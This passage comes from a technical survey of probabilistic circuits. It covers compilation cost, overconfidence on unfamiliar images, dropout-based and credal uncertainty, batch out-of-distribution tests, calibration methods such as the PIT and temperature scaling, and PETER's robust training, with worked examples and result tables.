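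A softer approach penalises a circuit during training when it breaks a rule. Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Human-Allied Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, did this with random circuits, using rules such as "the risk of gestational diabetes rises with age". The rules improved the test likelihood on all the datasets they tried. In one test, the benefit stayed about the same when random data replaced up to 40% of the examples that expressed a rule. They measured likelihood and didn't compare the circuits with neural classifiers, so this result doesn't show whether soft rules would protect a classifier against noise.

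The convolutional network was also a modest baseline. Chen and colleagues tuned its filters, dropout and learning rate, but acknowledge they can't guarantee it was the best possible network. A fairer test would have given it the same background knowledge as the circuit. The generative model that encodes this knowledge could also produce unlimited training images, with many kinds of noise, for a larger network. With 8,000 training images, the small network nearly matched the circuit on digits, so training a larger one this way might have closed much of the gap under the kinds of noise seen in training.

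### What compilation costs

Chen and colleagues measure a circuit's size by the number of entries in all its tensors, the arrays that hold its intermediate values.

| Task | Image size | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle shape | 10 × 10 | 3.5 million | 3.5 million |
| Rectangle shape | 20 × 20 | 224 million | Not reported |
| Rectangles | 30 × 30 | 681 million | Did not compile |
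| Digits | 10 × 10 | 2.3 million | 62 million |
| Digits | 22 × 22 | 2.55 billion | Did not compile |

The trained circuit for 20 by 20 rectangles stayed above 99% accuracy when the direction of the noise changed, while the convolutional network scored between 42% and 88%. The two largest circuits could be compiled but were too big to train reliably on an ordinary processor. Speed is less of a problem once a circuit has been compiled. On a laptop, Darwiche compiled a circuit with 95 million entries for 16 by 16 digits in 50 seconds, and evaluating it took 76 milliseconds.

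These sizes are large for such simple images. A digit fits in 28 positions in a 10 by 10 image, so there are only 280 clean digit images. A sum node with one product for each of them would represent the same distribution with about 28,000 links to input nodes, roughly 80 times fewer than the compiled circuit has entries. At 22 by 22 pixels, the same design would need about 1.5 million links instead of 2.55 billion entries. Most of the compiled circuit's size therefore comes from the general-purpose compiler, not the task. But listing every clean image quickly becomes impractical when an image has several independent parts, since three digits that can each be anywhere give about 22 million combinations.

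Compilation remains a bottleneck. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that no exact compiler can yet handle the rules of an ordinary 9 by 9 Sudoku, and develops approximate compilation for such problems.

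## Corrupted and unfamiliar images: when circuits are overconfident

The tests with missing pixels and noisy shapes measured accuracy, but not whether the classifiers were less confident when they were wrong. Many researchers expected circuits to be, because a circuit models its inputs and computes with them exactly. Peharz and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their random circuit model "knows what it does not know". Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* and found that circuits often give confident answers about images unlike anything in their training data.

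### House numbers against other photographs

They trained a random circuit to recognise digits in SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The circuit had five levels of splitting, five repeats, 20 nodes per region and 1.83 million parameters. They then tested it on photographs of objects and animals from CIFAR-100 and CINIC, and of scenes from LSUN. Any digit is a wrong answer for these images, so a good classifier should be unsure.

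Their measure of uncertainty was predictive entropy,

H = −Σ_c p(y_c | x) log p(y_c | x)

The entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.3 when ten classes are equally probable. For the photograph of a shoe that a circuit classified as a 3 with 99.9% confidence, it would be about 0.008. An image is flagged if its entropy is above a chosen threshold.

With the entropy threshold set to accept 95% of the SVHN test images, the circuit flagged only 24% of the LSUN images. A threshold of 0.05 caught 78.2% of the LSUN images, but it also rejected 28.7% of the SVHN images. Entropy therefore helped distinguish unfamiliar images, but not well enough to be a useful filter.

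High confidence can arise simply because an image has many values. An SVHN image has 3,072, one for each colour channel of each pixel. If each value's log-probability is on average 0.003 higher for a 3 than for an 8, the total difference is 9.2, which gives odds of about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the 3. As with the shoe, the odds can be this high even if the image fits neither digit.

The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images flagged, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. LeNet is an early convolutional network.

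| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Circuit, dropout sampling | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Circuit, tractable dropout inference | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Perceptron | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Perceptron, dropout sampling | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |
| LeNet | 17.1 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| LeNet, dropout sampling | 43.4 | 92.9 | 29.5 |

The plain circuit flagged more images than LeNet but only about half as many as the perceptron. Each score is the area under a curve that, unlike the one usually used in detection studies, doesn't count false alarms. A classifier that gave every image ten equal probabilities would therefore score 100. The perceptron may have been less sure about house numbers too, so the table doesn't show that it was better at telling the two kinds of image apart.

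### Dropout by sampling and in a single pass

Ventola and colleagues attribute the circuit's overconfidence to its failure to represent epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model itself. The circuit computes class probabilities as if its weights were certainly right, although it learned them from limited data.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed for neural networks in 2016, estimates a model's uncertainty by leaving dropout on after training. Each pass switches off a random set of connections. The average answer over many passes is the prediction, and the spread is the uncertainty estimate. The results in the table used 100 passes per image.

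Tractable dropout inference (TDI) replaces the sampling with algebra. It puts a random switch δᵢ on each edge from a sum node to a child. The switch is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so the node's value becomes

S = Σᵢ δᵢ wᵢ Nᵢ

The algorithm then passes means and variances up the graph instead of single values. For a sum node,

E[S] = q Σᵢ wᵢ E[Nᵢ]

Var[S] = q Σᵢ wᵢ² (Var[Nᵢ] + (1 − q) E[Nᵢ]²) + q² Σᵢ≠ⱼ wᵢwⱼ Cov[Nᵢ, Nⱼ]

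and for a product node,

E[P] = Πᵢ E[Nᵢ]

Var[P] = Πᵢ (Var[Nᵢ] + E[Nᵢ]²) − Πᵢ E[Nᵢ]²

The product rules rely on decomposability. A product node's children share no variables, so they share no nodes or switches, and their values vary independently. Input nodes have no switches and start with a variance of 0, though a user could set a larger variance to express prior knowledge.

When both features equal 1 and q = 0.9, the class-1 node of the two-feature circuit has children A = 0.81 and B = 0.01, with no switches below them.

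- Mean: 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 0.585
- Variance: 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.8² × 0.81² + 0.2² × 0.01²) = 0.0378

The standard deviation is 0.194, or 33% of the mean. Nearly all of it comes from one switch, because turning off A leaves a value of at most 0.002. If X₂ is 0 instead, A and B are equal and the standard deviation is 27% of the mean. That input is five times rarer, yet its relative spread is smaller. The spread measures how much a value depends on a few branches, not how unusual the input is.

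### How approximate the single pass is

TDI then converts the means and variances at the class nodes into a class probability, which is one class's value divided by the sum over all classes. The mean and variance of this ratio have no simple exact formula, so TDI uses a Taylor approximation.

In the example, the plain probability of class 1 is 0.722. The approximation lowers it to 0.712, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Calculating every combination of the four switches, except the one case in 10,000 where all four are off, gives a mean of 0.678 and a standard deviation of 0.23. The approximation misses most of the effect here because a single switch can remove almost all of a class's value.

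A larger circuit has more branches left when one is dropped, but also more levels at which a branch can be dropped. With five levels of splitting, each complete choice of branches passes through 31 sum nodes. If one branch carried nearly all the value at every node, the standard deviation at a class node would be about five times its mean. Taylor approximations are reliable only when the standard deviation is small compared with the mean.

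Product nodes that share nodes further down cause another difficulty, because their values vary together and no general formula gives their covariance. Ventola and colleagues note that the covariance is zero in a tree-shaped circuit and can be computed from the layer below in a random circuit. For other graphs, they propose either computing upper and lower bounds or ignoring the covariance, which amounts to giving each parent its own copy of a shared node. Depending on the approach, the amount of computation grows linearly or at most quadratically with the size of the circuit.

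Despite these approximations, TDI came close to the results of 100 sampled passes. Better evidence for TDI is that it roughly halved both kinds of error. With a threshold of 0.6, the circuit with TDI rejected 13.2% of house numbers and missed 10.2% of LSUN images. The plain circuit balanced the two errors best near a threshold of 0.05, where it rejected 28.7% of house numbers and missed 21.8% of LSUN images.

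The user has to choose the dropout rate, 1 − q. Ventola and colleagues used 0.1 for SVHN and 0.2 for MNIST, aiming for useful uncertainty estimates while preserving accuracy. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the relative variance in the two-feature example by 2.25. TDI doesn't match the rate to observed error frequencies, so it doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities.

### Rotated and corrupted digits

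The other two tests changed familiar images gradually. In the first, Ventola and colleagues trained on upright MNIST digits and rotated the test digits from 0 to 90 degrees in steps of five. Adding TDI did not change accuracy, but entropy began to rise at smaller angles and reached higher values than in the plain circuit. Even so, the average entropies in their plots remain below 0.3, about the entropy of a 91% to 9% split between two classes, which is very confident for a digit lying on its side.

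In the second, they applied 15 corruptions to the SVHN test images, including frost, Gaussian noise, brightness changes and elastic distortion, each at five severities. With TDI, entropy generally rose with severity, and it rose more than in the plain circuit. The exceptions were zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which barely reduced accuracy, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

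The circuit with TDI was also more accurate under elastic distortion and Gaussian noise. This is surprising, because the switches in a random circuit scale the mean of every class by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. The gain may come from the correction terms in the Taylor approximation or from dropout during training, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Neither test included a neural network or reported expected calibration error. Rising entropy is a change in the right direction, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated.

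### Input likelihood against predictive entropy

In the 2018 experiment, a circuit trained on MNIST clearly separated house numbers from MNIST digits. This does not contradict the findings above, because the experiment used the input likelihood p(x), while the 2023 study used the entropy of the class probabilities. As in the shoe example, a circuit can assign an image a very low p(x) and still give one class a high probability.

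The training also differed. The 2018 circuit was trained with λ = 0.2, partly to fit the distribution of the pixels. The appendix of the 2023 paper gives λ = 1, which means pure cross-entropy in the objective of Peharz and colleagues. The appendix describes this as maximising the class-conditional likelihood, which could be mistaken for generative training, but Ventola and colleagues write in their conference slides that the overconfidence appears "in discriminative setting". The parameter counts also imply that the 2023 circuits learned the variances of their Gaussians, whereas the variances in the 2018 circuits were fixed at 1.

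Cross-entropy training barely constrains p(x), so there would be little reason to trust the 2023 circuit's likelihoods. The 2018 paper reports no entropies for the house numbers. Neither study shows whether generative training would have made the class probabilities less confident on LSUN. It might not have, because small differences between classes would still add up over thousands of values.

Likelihood and entropy also detect different problems. The ambiguous 2s that the 2018 circuit misclassified had high likelihoods, so only their entropy could have revealed the problem. A photograph of a bedroom should have a low likelihood, whatever its entropy. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the related argument that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as a model sees more familiar data and disappears with enough of it, even though unfamiliar inputs still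 exist. Under TDI, the spread may remain, but only because the user sets a fixed dropout rate.

Likelihood isn't a reliable signal of unfamiliar inputs either. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a "likelihood paradox" in which generative models give unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones. A single Gaussian component over 784 pixels, each with variance 1, shows how this can happen. Images drawn from it lie at an average squared distance of 784 from its centre, so their log-density is on average 392 lower than that of an image at the centre, which the component would almost never produce. Typicality tests therefore flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low.

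### Letting the weights vary within sets

*Credal Sum-Product Networks* (Mauá, Cozman and colleagues, 2017) takes an older approach to uncertain weights. It lets the weights of each sum node range over a set of possible values, called a credal set, instead of using random switches. The circuit then returns a lowest and a highest probability. A prediction is robust if the same class is most probable for every permitted choice of weights.

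Robustness here is measured by how far the weights can move before the predicted class changes. For a given ε, each sum node may replace its weights w with (1 − ε)w + εv, where v is any set of weights that add up to 1. The node's lowest possible value is then (1 − ε) times its usual value plus ε times its smallest child value, and its highest possible value uses the largest child value instead.

Take the two-feature circuit again, with both features 1, and let only the weights within each class vary. The lowest value for class 1 and the highest for class 0 are equal when

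(1 − ε) × 0.65 + ε × 0.01 = (1 − ε) × 0.25 + ε × 0.81

which gives ε = 1/3. Class 1 is the robust answer for any smaller ε. When X₂ is missing, the probability of class 1 drops from 0.722 to 0.685, but the limit is still 1/3, so robustness and confidence are different quantities.

Mauá and colleagues tested the index on handwritten digits, with 70 images of each digit. The circuit was trained on half of the images and classified 99.31% of the rest correctly. The median robustness was 0.0363 for correct predictions and 0.0029 for wrong ones. The gap between the two highest class probabilities was almost useless for finding errors, with medians of 0.0909 for correct predictions and 0.0880 for wrong ones. Even with repeated splits, the figures for wrong predictions come from few distinct images, because at this accuracy a test set of 350 images contains only two or three errors.

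All the test images were ordinary digits, so the experiment shows that the index can find likely mistakes but doesn't test whether it can detect unfamiliar inputs. Ventola and colleagues make the same distinction about the follow-up, *Robustifying sum-product networks* (Mauá, Conaty and Cozman, 2018), which deals with errors on familiar data when training examples are scarce. In work on neural networks rather than circuits, *probly* (2026) compared ways of flagging unfamiliar photographs, using a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Methods based on credal sets were among the best.

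Computing the lowest and highest probability of a complete input takes polynomial time. Checking whether one class beats another under every permitted set of weights is coNP-complete in general, so no efficient method is likely to exist. With a single class variable, the check takes polynomial time if every internal node has at most one parent. Many learned circuits meet this condition, but random circuits don't, because many products share the same nodes.

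### Testing a batch instead of one input

Entropy, TDI and the credal index are each computed for one input at a time. Bhumika K and colleagues instead test whether a whole batch could have come from the distribution that a circuit has learned. For each input, they record a vector of the probabilities at a chosen set of nodes, rather than using only the root. They average these vectors over the batch and measure the distance from this average to the one the circuit predicts for its own distribution. They call this the hierarchical likelihood distance (HLD).

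For example, in the two-feature circuit, X₁ is 1 in 54% of cases. The input node for X₁ in component A returns 0.9 for a 1 and 0.1 for a 0, so its expected value is 0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.1 = 0.532. In a batch where X₁ is 1 in 90% of the rows, the node's average output is 0.82. A large batch with this average is unusual, even though no single row in it is.

Computing the expected value at a node requires multiplying that node's distribution by the circuit's marginal over the same variables, so the exact calculation needs a structured-decomposable circuit. Similar products give the covariances, which the test uses to compute an approximate threshold, so a user can set the threshold without stored training data. The method so far covers only discrete variables.

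Bhumika K and colleagues trained each circuit on a single class from a dataset and treated the other classes as unfamiliar. They set the threshold to target a 5% false-alarm rate. The table gives averages over five tabular datasets, with false alarms measured on real held-out data. TDI here refers to their adaptation of the method to batches.

| Rows in batch | HLD: detected | HLD: false alarms | Root likelihood: detected | Root likelihood: false alarms | TDI: detected | TDI: false alarms |
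|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 6.5% | 27.6% | 5.4% | 27.5% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 8.6% | 54.2% | 7.0% | 54.4% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 17.8% | 77.4% | 44.6% | 78.5% | 42.8% |

HLD flags single unfamiliar rows hardly more often than familiar ones. With 100 rows, it detects nearly every shift, while the root likelihood detects about half. Maximum mean discrepancy, a standard test that compares two samples, came closest to HLD. It detected 97.9% of shifts at 100 rows, but its false-alarm rate reached 80.7% at 1,000 rows.

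False alarms increase with batch size because no circuit matches its data perfectly, and a large enough batch reveals the mismatch. With batches of 1,000 black-and-white MNIST digits, HLD's false-alarm rate was 17.8% when the images were shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and 82.3% at the full 28 by 28. The test is calibrated for data drawn from the circuit, so its calibration on real data depends on how well the circuit fits that data.

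These results also qualify the 2018 finding about p(x). On the small MNIST digits, the root likelihood flagged 49.8% of individual digits from an unfamiliar class, with 7.9% false alarms. Telling a 6 from a 0 this way is much harder than telling a photograph from a digit. TDI performed almost exactly like the root likelihood throughout, which is not very surprising because a circuit trained on one class has no competing class probabilities whose entropy could rise.

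*Membership Circuits*, by Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues, addresses single inputs. Its method uses the circuit's structure to compute exact p-values. Bhumika K and colleagues describe this as combining p-values from individual nodes on the way up to the root.

### Neural classifiers under corruption

The perceptron and LeNet are old designs, and current networks can behave quite differently. The usual view of neural network calibration comes from two studies. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the networks of the time were systematically overconfident, and in 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration worsened as test data moved further from the training data.

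Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, repeated such tests on six networks trained on ImageNet, using 19 corruptions at five severities and two collections of new photographs. As in earlier tests, calibration error rose as corruption got heavier for ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer. ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which had much more pretraining, started out underconfident, and their calibration error fell as corruption got heavier.

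On clean images, ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with a calibration error of 0.038. On ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs, calibration error fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older ones.

The improvement comes partly from two errors cancelling. Corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, which worsens the calibration of an overconfident network and improves that of an underconfident one. A network that is 77% confident and 86% accurate on clean images would become perfectly calibrated if blur reduced its accuracy to 77% and left its confidence unchanged, but its confidence could not then be used to detect the blur. For the same reason, recalibrating on clean images can worsen calibration on corrupted ones, as it did for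 EVA under the two heaviest levels of corruption.

The pattern also depends on the data. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, calibration error rose along with classification error, as in older networks. They suggest that the robustness on ImageNet comes from pretraining on huge numbers of similar images rather than from the networks' design.

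Larger shifts can still cause extreme overconfidence. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55% for uncorrected networks trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained models on satellite and aerial images. Under most conditions, ranking the models by accuracy agreed moderately well with ranking them by calibration. Under severe sensor noise the agreement fell almost to zero, so accuracy was no longer a good guide to which model was best calibrated.

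## Recalibrating a trained circuit and hardening it against noise

Training can leave a circuit overconfident even though its arithmetic is exact. Two proposals from 2026 try to repair a trained circuit instead of replacing it. Probabilistic calibrated circuits adjust an input variable so that the stored distribution better matches held-out data. PETER changes the circuit's weights so that corrupted inputs no longer get extremely low probabilities.

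### Checking a conditional distribution

The first repair addresses circuits that fit the joint distribution well but give miscalibrated conditional probabilities. Maternus Herold and Konstantin von Gaisberg-Helfenberg, who wrote the ICLR Blogposts overview of circuits and uncertainty, propose it and measure the error with the probability integral transform (PIT). *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings* (2024) traces the use of PIT as a calibration check to a 1984 paper by Dawid.

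The transform replaces an observed value x with the share of the predicted distribution that lies at or below it:

z = F(x | y)

Here y stands for whatever else is known. Suppose that a circuit models body temperature as a mixture of a fever component centred on 39 °C and a normal component centred on 37 °C, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Given a patient's other symptoms, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If the thermometer shows 38.5 °C, about 16% of the fever component and nearly all of the normal one lie below the reading, so

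z = 0.9 × 0.159 + 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.243

A circuit computes this exactly in two passes. In the first, the input nodes for temperature return the probability of a value of at most 38.5, and in the second they return 1. Dividing the first result by the second gives z.

If the predicted distributions are correct, 10% of readings fall below their predicted 10% point, 20% below their 20% point, and so on. The z-values of many patients then spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the circuit predicts a Gaussian with the right centre but half the true standard deviation, about 26% of the z-values fall below 0.1 and another 26% above 0.9, instead of 10% each. A histogram with high ends like this indicates that the predictions are too narrow. A hump in the middle indicates that they are too wide, and a slope that they are too high or too low. Herold and von Gaisberg-Helfenberg measure the calibration error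 as the distance between the distribution of the z-values and the uniform one.

### Transforming an input

Their remedy passes x through a function g before it reaches the circuit:

p_cal(x, y) = p(g(x), y) × |g′(x)|

The derivative g′ keeps the total probability at 1. For the too-narrow Gaussian with centre μ, the right choice is g(x) = μ + (x − μ)/2. A reading two degrees from the centre then enters the circuit as if it were one degree away, which doubles the standard deviation of the predicted distribution.

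The result can still be a circuit because g changes only one variable. Each input node f(x) over that variable becomes f(g(x)) × |g′(x)|, and the rest of the graph stays the same. Decomposability ensures that only one factor of each product contains x, and smoothness that every branch of a sum contains it, so each term is multiplied by |g′(x)| exactly once. If g is increasing and covers the whole range of x, each new input node still integrates to 1, and the circuit sums out missing values as before.

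Quantile recalibration, a more general method, corrects the z-values themselves. Kuleshov and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) describes it. Let T(u) be the share of z-values at or below u. In the Gaussian example, T(0.1) is 0.26 because 26% of readings fall below the predicted 10% point. Replacing F(x | y) with T(F(x | y)) makes the new z-values uniform by construction. However, this replacement multiplies the density by a factor that depends on x and y together, which generally won't fit into the input nodes for x. A function of x alone does fit, but it can't widen the predicted temperatures for one group of patients and narrow them for another where the two groups' temperatures overlap.

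Herold and von Gaisberg-Helfenberg give the check and the formula, and claim that a valid circuit can represent the result exactly if g has certain properties. They present no proof or experiment and leave the details to an "upcoming publication", which did not appear in a search. The claim is plausible because they describe their method as a special case of probabilistic flow circuits, an existing design whose input nodes pass a simple distribution through an invertible function. How much the method improves calibration on real data is unknown.

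### Uniform z-values with wrong class probabilities

The check can also miss an error that matters for classification. Suppose a measurement averages 1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. With equal priors, a reading of x gives log-odds of 2x for class 1, so a reading of 0.7 gives a probability of 0.80. If the data contain the reading three times and the circuit treats the three columns as independent, the log-odds become 6x and the probability becomes 0.985, the same error as with the three copied yes-or-no features.

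The PIT doesn't detect it. The circuit has the right distribution for each column given the class, so each column's z-values are exactly uniform. They stay uniform if y also includes the other two columns, even though those columns determine the reading exactly, because the circuit's prediction doesn't depend on them once the class is given. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) notes more generally that many incorrect predictions can pass this kind of test, and so can predictions too vague to be useful.

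Recalibration doesn't help here either. The derivative of g cancels when the circuit computes class probabilities, so recalibrating only evaluates the old classifier at g(x) instead of x. Setting g(x) = x/3 for all three columns would reduce the log-odds from 6x to the correct 2x, but it would also triple the centres and standard deviations of the predicted readings, and the z-values would no longer be uniform. A user who follows the PIT would therefore leave the inputs unchanged, and the 0.985 would not change.

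Multivariate versions of the PIT can detect errors in how variables depend on each other. Correcting such an error in a circuit generally requires more than applying a separate function to each variable.

### Temperature scaling and its successors

For class probabilities there is a more direct repair, which Guo and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2017. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T:

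p′ = σ(log(p / (1 − p)) / T)

With more than two classes, temperature scaling divides the log-probability of each class by T, exponentiates, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The user chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out examples. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The order of the classes doesn't change, so neither does accuracy. Taking the cube root of the odds, which corrected the circuit with three copies, is the case T = 3.

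Scaling by a single number is often enough to calibrate a network on data like its training data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that scaling reduced the expected calibration errors of four networks trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 from 3.5–4.6% to 1.1–1.8%. On ImageNet, Hekler and colleagues reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error from 9.4% to 1.6% and the Vision Transformer's from 3.8% to 2.1%.

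Newer methods allow more complicated corrections. Matrix scaling multiplies the list of log-probabilities by a matrix and adds a constant for each class. It has 110 parameters for 10 classes and 10,100 for 100, so it easily overfits a small held-out set. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the parameters to limit this overfitting. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each on one trained model and one dataset. It ranks the methods by Brier score, because sorting predictions into bins can lower the calibration error while making the predictions worse overall.

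The benchmark contains no circuits. In its 20 experiments on multiclass images, structured matrix scaling beat nearly 95% of the other methods on average, while the uncorrected network beat fewer than 20%. Unpenalised matrix scaling hardly improved on temperature scaling across the multiclass benchmarks. In 832 two-class experiments with older models for tabular data, such as random forests and boosted trees, no method consistently improved on the original probabilities.

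Some recent work changes the objective instead. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, argue that fitting a correction by log loss or Brier score can overfit, and they propose an objective with a bound on the remaining error. They report better results than older methods, but CalArena doesn't include their method. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) builds the correction into network training.

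Circuits are therefore unlikely to keep an advantage in calibration on familiar data. A neural network can achieve most of this calibration by fitting one extra parameter on a held-out set, and d'Hondt and colleagues found that a circuit was initially worse calibrated than most competing models on small tabular datasets.

Missing inputs leave more room for an advantage. If any of 20 features can be missing, there are more than a million patterns of missing features, and each might need a different temperature. A circuit with the right joint distribution needs no temperature scaling, but one with the wrong distribution may need a different temperature for each pattern, just as a network may. Scaling the circuit's class probabilities also makes its answers for different patterns inconsistent with any single joint distribution. Herold and von Gaisberg-Helfenberg's method would at least keep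 the answers consistent, because it changes the joint distribution itself.

A correction fitted to clean data soon stops helping as corruption increases. At the two heaviest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034. Hekler and colleagues also found that recalibration improved ConvNeXt's calibration on newly collected photographs but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, scaling barely changed the average calibration error of models pretrained on satellite images under heavy cloud (0.400 before, 0.403 after). *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) presents a method that beat ordinary temperature scaling at every level of corruption on CIFAR-100, but its error still rose with each level. The input transformation for circuits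 would probably have the same weakness, since it is also fitted to familiar data.

### Training against the worst nearby distribution

Ciotinga, Dai and Choi (2026), in *PETER*, prepare a circuit for corrupted data without needing examples of the corruption, or any data at all. Their method starts from a trained circuit P̂ and looks for a circuit P that gives high likelihood even under the worst distribution Q near P̂:

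maximise over P the minimum over Q of E_Q[log P(X)], with distance(P̂, Q) ≤ ε

For example, suppose a model gives the rare value of a yes-or-no variable a probability of 0.001. Each time noise flips the variable to that value, the log-likelihood drops by 6.9. Raising the probability to 0.05 reduces that drop to 2.9, but lowers the log-likelihood by 0.05 when the variable isn't flipped. With 70 such variables, all independent, this change lowers the log-likelihood of a clean row by about 3.5 and raises that of a row with three flips by about 8.4.

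Nearness here means Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For yes-or-no variables, the distance between two rows is the number of values that differ. If a variable is 1 with probability 0.9 under P̂ and 0.7 under Q, a probability of 0.2 has to move by one flip, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2. Setting ε to 3 allows changes that average up to three flips per row, and the distributions within that distance form the Wasserstein ball.

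Finding the cheapest way to move the probability is #P-hard in general, even when all the variables are independent. The Circuit-Wasserstein distance, which Ciotinga and Choi introduced in 2025, avoids this by considering only plans that follow the graph. It requires structured-decomposable circuits that split their variables in the same way, and it compares matching nodes from the bottom up:

- At two input nodes, it is the ordinary Wasserstein distance between two simple distributions.
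- At two product nodes, it is the sum of the distances between matching children.
- At two sum nodes, a small linear program finds the cheapest way to turn one set of weights into the other, where moving weight from child i to child j costs the distance between those children.

In the two-feature circuit, each feature is 1 with probability 0.9 under component A and 0.1 under B, so the distance between A and B is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Class 1 mixes A and B with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and class 0 with weights 0.3 and 0.7. Turning class 1 into class 0 moves a weight of 0.5 from A to B, so the distance between the classes is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which here equals the true Wasserstein distance.

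The Circuit-Wasserstein distance can be larger than the true Wasserstein distance, because the optimal transport plan may not follow the circuit's graph. For example, suppose one sum node mixes "always 0" and "always 1" equally, and another mixes two fair coins equally. Both describe the same fair coin, so the true distance is 0. But each child of the first node is 0.5 away from each child of the second, so the Circuit-Wasserstein distance is 0.5. A ball of radius ε under the Circuit-Wasserstein distance therefore leaves out some distributions whose true distance is within ε, and the circuit gets no protection against them.

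### The alternating updates

PETER begins with P and Q as copies of the trained circuit and alternates between them.

1. It draws samples from Q and changes P's weights to make those samples more probable.
2. It then takes several steps on Q, changing its weights to lower the sum of P's log-likelihood under Q and a penalty for distance from P̂.
3. After each step on Q, it raises the penalty if Q is more than ε away and lowers it if Q is closer.

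Gradients for the distance come from the solutions to the linear programs, which give the change in each program's optimal value when a weight changes slightly. These gradients jump as the weights change, but Ciotinga and colleagues report stable training and almost no violations of the distance limit.

The expected log-likelihood E_Q[log P(X)] can be computed exactly only if the circuits are deterministic as well as structured-decomposable. In a deterministic circuit, at most one term of each sum is non-zero, so the logarithm can pass through the sum. In other circuits, computing this expectation is #P-hard. For such circuits, PETER estimates the expectation from samples when updating P and replaces it with the upper bound log E_Q[P(X)] when updating Q. PETER can compute this bound exactly because the two circuits can be multiplied.

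The bound makes Q a weaker adversary. Suppose Q puts half its weight on rows with a probability of 0.1 under P and half on rows with a probability of 0.00001. The expected log-likelihood is −6.9, but the bound is −3.0, and making the improbable rows even less probable would hardly change the bound. The experiments used hidden Chow-Liu trees, which aren't deterministic, so the results come from this approximate version.

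### Seven binary datasets

Ciotinga and colleagues compared PETER with ordinary maximum likelihood, which also supplied PETER's starting circuit, and with a robust method that Peddi, Rahman and Gogate published in 2022. The 2022 method trains a circuit from scratch while an adversary flips a limited number of values in each row to make the data less probable. The seven datasets have between 16 and about 1,000 yes-or-no variables. They tested each method on the original test rows, on rows with one, three or five random flips, and on rows with the same number of adversarial flips. The adversarial flips were chosen one at a time, each to reduce the likelihood under the maximum-likelihood circuit the most.

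The table gives average log-likelihoods per row for three flips, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Clean: plain | Clean: PETER | Random: plain | Random: PETER | Adversarial: plain | Adversarial: PETER | Adversarial: 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLTCS | −6.09 | −7.79 | −11.46 | −9.79 | −18.43 | −11.56 | −11.14 |
| MSNBC | −6.43 | −8.69 | −11.29 | −9.99 | −19.88 | −10.96 | −11.52 |
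| Plants | −14.46 | −16.16 | −26.26 | −23.31 | −38.81 | −26.69 | −23.22 |
| Netflix | −57.59 | −58.09 | −59.56 | −59.69 | −67.12 | −65.06 | −63.08 |
| DNA | −79.97 | −82.62 | −90.33 | −88.07 | −102.88 | −90.70 | −93.38 |
| Movie | −52.81 | −53.38 | −69.77 | −68.91 | −79.51 | −67.62 | −69.61 |
| BBC | −250.20 | −250.55 | −258.74 | −258.82 | −275.07 | −266.11 | −262.65 |

On Plants, PETER loses 1.70 on clean rows and gains 2.95 on rows with three random flips. In a mix of the two, PETER has the higher average likelihood only when more than 37% of rows are corrupted. With adversarial flips, the gain is 12.12 and the threshold falls to about 12%.

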